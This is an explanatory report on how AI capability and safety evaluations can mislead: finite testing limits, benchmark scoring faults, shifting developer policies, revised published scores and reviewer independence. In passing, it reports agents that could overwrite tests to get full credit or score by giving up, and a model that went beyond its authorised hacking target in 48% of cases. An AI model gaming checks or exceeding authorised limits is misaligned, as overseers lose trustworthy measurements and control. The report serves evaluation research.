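Even well-chosen tasks cover only a small part of a capability. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on some tasks can justify a claim about a whole family of tasks. They assume that the model stays fixed and that the evaluator knows exactly which tasks belong to the family but sees only the model's scored responses. The evaluator may use earlier results to choose the next question.

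Claims about averages are the easier kind. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model makes mistakes for each of 100 customers, who ask different mixtures of questions. If no two customers share any questions, the evaluator needs a separate sample for each. If the mixtures overlap, one sample from a common pool can serve everyone. To estimate the error rate for one customer, the evaluator weights each result by

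*p*(*z*) / *q*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is how common question *z* is for that customer and *q*(*z*) is how common it is in the pool. If each customer uses a different half of the pool, the weights are all 2 or 0, and the evaluator needs about twice as many questions as for a single customer.

Wu and colleagues describe the overlap by a quantity *V*, which is at most 1 in this example and grows as the mixtures become more different. With *m* customers, a sample size proportional to

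(1 + *V*) log(*m*/*δ*) / *ε*²

is enough to bring every estimate within *ε* of the truth with probability 1 − *δ*. The logarithm is the price of making many estimates at once. With a total error rate of 5%, 100 estimates take about two and a half times as many questions as one. The 100 customers therefore need about five times the sample for one customer if their questions overlap as described, and about 250 times if they don't overlap. Wu and colleagues also prove that sampling from a pool can't do much better, provided that no customer relies heavily on questions that are very rare in the pool.

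It is much harder to justify a claim that a model always follows a rule. The claim that a model adds correctly covers every pair of numbers, and all its failures could be among pairs that nobody tested. Imagine one model that never fails and another that fails only on a single block of inputs at a random place. If the test misses the block, the results are identical. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that if an input has *n* bits and

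*T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2<sup>*n*−2</sup>,

then no evaluator who asks *T* questions can count the failing inputs to within *M* and be right at least two thirds of the time. For example, two 32-bit numbers make a 64-bit input, so a billion tests can't determine the number of failures to within 2.3 billion.

Random tests can show that failures are rare, even though they can't rule them out across about 18 billion billion possible inputs. If a model made no mistakes on a billion random tests, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a billion. That is good enough for ordinary arithmetic, but it may not be for a safeguard against misuse, because attackers look for the rare failures.

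The proof concerns logic circuits, and Wu and colleagues only expect similar limits to hold for neural networks. Knowing more about a model can also remove the problem. If the evaluator knew that a model always computes a parity function (whether the number of 1s in certain positions is even or odd), any wrong version would fail on exactly half of all inputs. The chance that twenty random tests would all miss the mistake is less than one in a million. Nobody has such knowledge about a language model, but the example gives one reason to let evaluators study a model's internals as well as its answers.

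The least realistic assumption is that the evaluator knows the whole family of tasks. That is plausible for addition but not for "AI research", which will include tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Wu and colleagues leave such cases to future work and, for now, recommend that a capability claim state its assumptions about the tasks it covers.

### When the scoring is wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find faults in tests of AI agents. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the capability in question (task validity), and that the scoring should give credit only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity). The checklist also covers how a benchmark's developers report its results and weaknesses.

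Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some of the errors reached 100% in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
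| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks involve a request that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the benchmark gives credit if the booking data stay unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

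This fault can also distort comparisons between agents that do real work. Suppose two agents both complete half of the possible tasks. The first correctly refuses half of the impossible requests, and the second gives up whenever a request looks difficult, which includes all the impossible ones. The first would score 50% and the second 69%. With a few hundred tasks, this difference would be highly significant, although the higher score may only reflect a habit of giving up.

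Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. For one kind of attack, the benchmark gave credit for a "SLEEP" command in the database log even if the database had never executed it. This fault raised measured performance by 32.5%. For another kind, agents could contact a forbidden server directly instead of making the application do so, and closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Altogether, repairs made using the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed.

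Errors like those in CVE-Bench would make a model look more dangerous than it is, while broken tasks like those in OSWorld could hide a dangerous ability. A developer therefore can't assume that scoring mistakes will only overstate the danger.

The checklist gives one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, so its score doesn't show how serious a fault is. Keeping agents away from the tests is a single item, but failing it was enough to make a perfect score on SWE-Lancer meaningless. Before testing any real agent, an evaluator could easily run one that does nothing and one that only tries to cheat. If either scores well, the evaluator knows that something is wrong without having to guess which item to check.

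### Faulty checks and arbitrary cut-offs

Checks on a benchmark can be wrong as well. Li and colleagues studied audits that edit test questions in two ways. Rewording a question should hardly affect the score, whereas changing its meaning should usually affect it a lot. They compare the two with the ratio

*R* = *d*<sub>meaning</sub> / max(*d*<sub>wording</sub>, 0.01),

where each *d* is the average change in score. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

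They applied this audit to five safety benchmarks and two small models, and found several mistakes in their own software. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, the software treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. One model's score of 99% therefore looked like excellent fairness, when the model was choosing the stereotype almost every time.

Li and colleagues introduced another mistake while fixing an earlier one. The new scoring program looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words and usually found neither. Rewording therefore had no effect on the score, and changing the meaning moved it by 0.2 only because the correct labels had changed. With the change from rewording set to a minimum of 0.01, the ratio would be 0.2/0.01, or 20, which is an outstanding result even though the score mostly didn't depend on the model's output. The ratio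 would be 200 with a minimum of 0.001, and 2 with a minimum of 0.1.

One of Li and colleagues' six checks would catch this case, because it requires that rewording change the score by at least 0.02. They acknowledge that 0.02 and 0.01 are engineering choices with no statistical basis. On 200 questions, two standard errors can be about 0.07, so a change of 0.02 could easily be noise.

They then varied the cut-offs to see how much the results depended on them. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have received the top grade, because two of the six checks were not yet in operation. Two had reached the next grade, "exploratory", and the other eight had failed a check, used unvalidated scoring or been unsuitable for the audit. Replacing 0.02 with 0.01 or 0.05 changed none of these verdicts, but at 0.1 both "exploratory" results would have lost their grade.

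This gives some reassurance about 0.02, but the same people chose both the cut-off and the range of alternatives. The *AgentStripes* ratings showed how much can depend on a single cut-off. It is better to start with the decision the test will inform and ask how large an error would change it. This still requires judgement, but readers can then argue about the reasons instead of just a number.

Some arbitrariness in a pass threshold is unavoidable, and it is fairly harmless if the threshold is fixed before the results are known. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 48, but drivers can follow it and the police can enforce it. The limit would be useless if drivers could change it after the police had measured their speed.

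### Anthropic's cyber category

Developers change their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability that might require stronger safeguards. The category covered sophisticated destructive attacks, including the discovery of unknown flaws and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. It was never a formal threshold, because Anthropic did not yet know where to set one. The company promised to consult experts, test its models, document notable results and settle the question in a future version.

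Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. It no longer has a cyber category, and the list of changes gives no reason for the removal.

Anthropic gave reasons for the rewrite as a whole. It had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than expected, because models came close to thresholds and tests didn't show whether they had crossed them. It also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and that the political climate made government action less likely. These reasons don't explain the cyber decision very well, because the cyber category had no preset level and required only investigation, which Anthropic could do by itself.

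In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objected that Anthropic had dropped cyber capabilities, which OpenAI and Google both treat as a core test, and speculated that it may have done so because its models would meet any threshold. He also objected more broadly that Anthropic now asks itself for a "strong argument" that its models are safe and also decides which arguments are strong. GovAI, a research organisation, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow, although it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

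Six weeks after the new version took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete a simulated attack on a company network. Version 2.2 would not have triggered safeguards automatically either. But outsiders could have asked for the cyber assessment that Anthropic had promised and judged the company's decision against it.

Developers have good reason to update their rules, but updates make it harder to compare verdicts over time. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months, so a statement that a model is below Anthropic's thresholds means little without a version number. A developer could reduce the problem by judging each new model under both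 the old and the new rules for a transition period and explaining every category it removes.

### OpenAI's revised scores

Published results can change too. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours, and some had changed again by the next day.

| Score | First copy, 3 September | About three hours later | 4 September |
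|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Not every edit favoured Astra. OpenAI also raised the scores of two Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

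OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates for the models people can use. By that standard, the 11.5% for Sol was a mistake because it came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. The company was considering a return to 5.5%. A version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that includes the revised medical scores gives 5.5% for Sol and 87.8% for Fable 5.1, so both numbers appear to have returned to their original values.

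Noise could plausibly explain some of this. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, in which case the fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of only four answers. The hallucination rates are harder to judge because the document that should describe the test doesn't give the number of items, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini. With 100 items in each of two independent runs, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be less than one standard error. With 5,000 items in each, it would be more than six standard errors, which chance would be very unlikely to produce.

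Small edits to a reported score can change whether a model passes. If a rule required a hallucination rate below 3%, Astra would have failed in the first copy, passed that evening and failed again the next day. The changes to Sol's ExploitBench score also affect comparisons. Astra scored 39% on the same test, which is about seven times Sol's score if that is 5.5%, but only about three and a half times if it is 11.5%.

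Reuel and Hardy suspect that developers rerun evaluations under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and the test settings are often still changing just before launch. Either way, readers need to know what changed, and Chen would like companies to disclose it. The public log that Li and colleagues recommend for audits would also work here. It records each fault's original number, corrected number and cause, and how it was discovered.

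### When the claimant chooses the judge

Outside reviewers can catch such problems only if they get enough access and can publish what they find. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives its reviewers fairly strong rights. They receive the company's risk report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any of their disagreements depend on redacted material. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

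The policy gives reviewers much less control over when a review happens and what follows from it. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, in consultation with its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The policy requires a review only if the report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic has judged capable of dramatically speeding up research. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below that level, the policy does not require a review that could catch the mistake. Anthropic can still choose to ask for a review, as it did when METR examined its pace of research. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, and the policy does not require them to wait for the review.

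If a reviewer is allowed to disclose redactions, as METR was in its Anthropic study, readers at least know that something was removed. A right to approve publication, such as OpenAI had over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, is more worrying because a developer could block a whole report without the public knowing.

Suppose an evaluator gives a favourable verdict to 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report is then 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Now suppose a developer privately hires three such evaluators and publishes only a favourable report. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the developer will have a favourable report to publish for 99.9% of safe models and 49% of unsafe ones. The published report is now only about twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, even though its author was honest. Announcing every outside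 evaluation before it begins would solve this, because readers would notice the missing reports.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when full publication would be dangerous. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the materials needed to check it. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers.

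| Who can check the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|
| Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Nobody outside | Background information only |

Under these rules, a developer that lets nobody see its biological tests could still mention them, but not use them to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Reviewers would also question the choice of tier, so authors couldn't restrict a claim just to avoid scrutiny. This is a sensible compromise because a developer may have good reason to keep evidence secret, but secrecy doesn't make the claim better supported. The rules have limited reach, since NeurIPS can reject a paper but can't stop a developer that dislikes the conditions from publishing the same claim on its own website.

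### Public rules and secret tasks

Once a rule is public, developers can aim for it. Sometimes this is intended, as when a safety standard leads companies to build better safeguards, but a developer can also prepare narrowly for a test it knows about. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models go beyond their authorised target in a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This could mean that Astra respects limits much better in general, or that OpenAI fixed only the failure everyone was watching for. A different test, written by someone else, would help distinguish these explanations.

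Scores can fall sharply when the tasks are new. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on the original ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the models might have encountered those flaws before, so it built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. The new tasks may be harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much familiarity helped. But with a pass mark of 75%, both models would have passed the original version and failed the new one. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis has added more private test sets to its index to prevent gaming.

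Keeping the pass rule secret is much less useful than keeping the tasks secret. Knowing that an agent needs a held-out gain of at least 2 points doesn't help its developer cheat if the developer doesn't know the tasks. A public danger threshold does let a developer aim just below it, but the developer usually writes that threshold itself, so secrecy would hide it only from outsiders. If Anthropic's earlier policy had been private, nobody outside the company could have noticed the missing cyber category.

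An evaluator can make later changes to secret tasks detectable. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the tasks and the scoring program, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files. After retiring the tasks, it releases the files so that anyone can check them against the hash. The hash doesn't show that the tasks were good, and an evaluator could hash several sets and reveal only the most convenient one. It should therefore register a single hash for each claim with someone else, and let an independent reviewer inspect the tasks while they are still secret.
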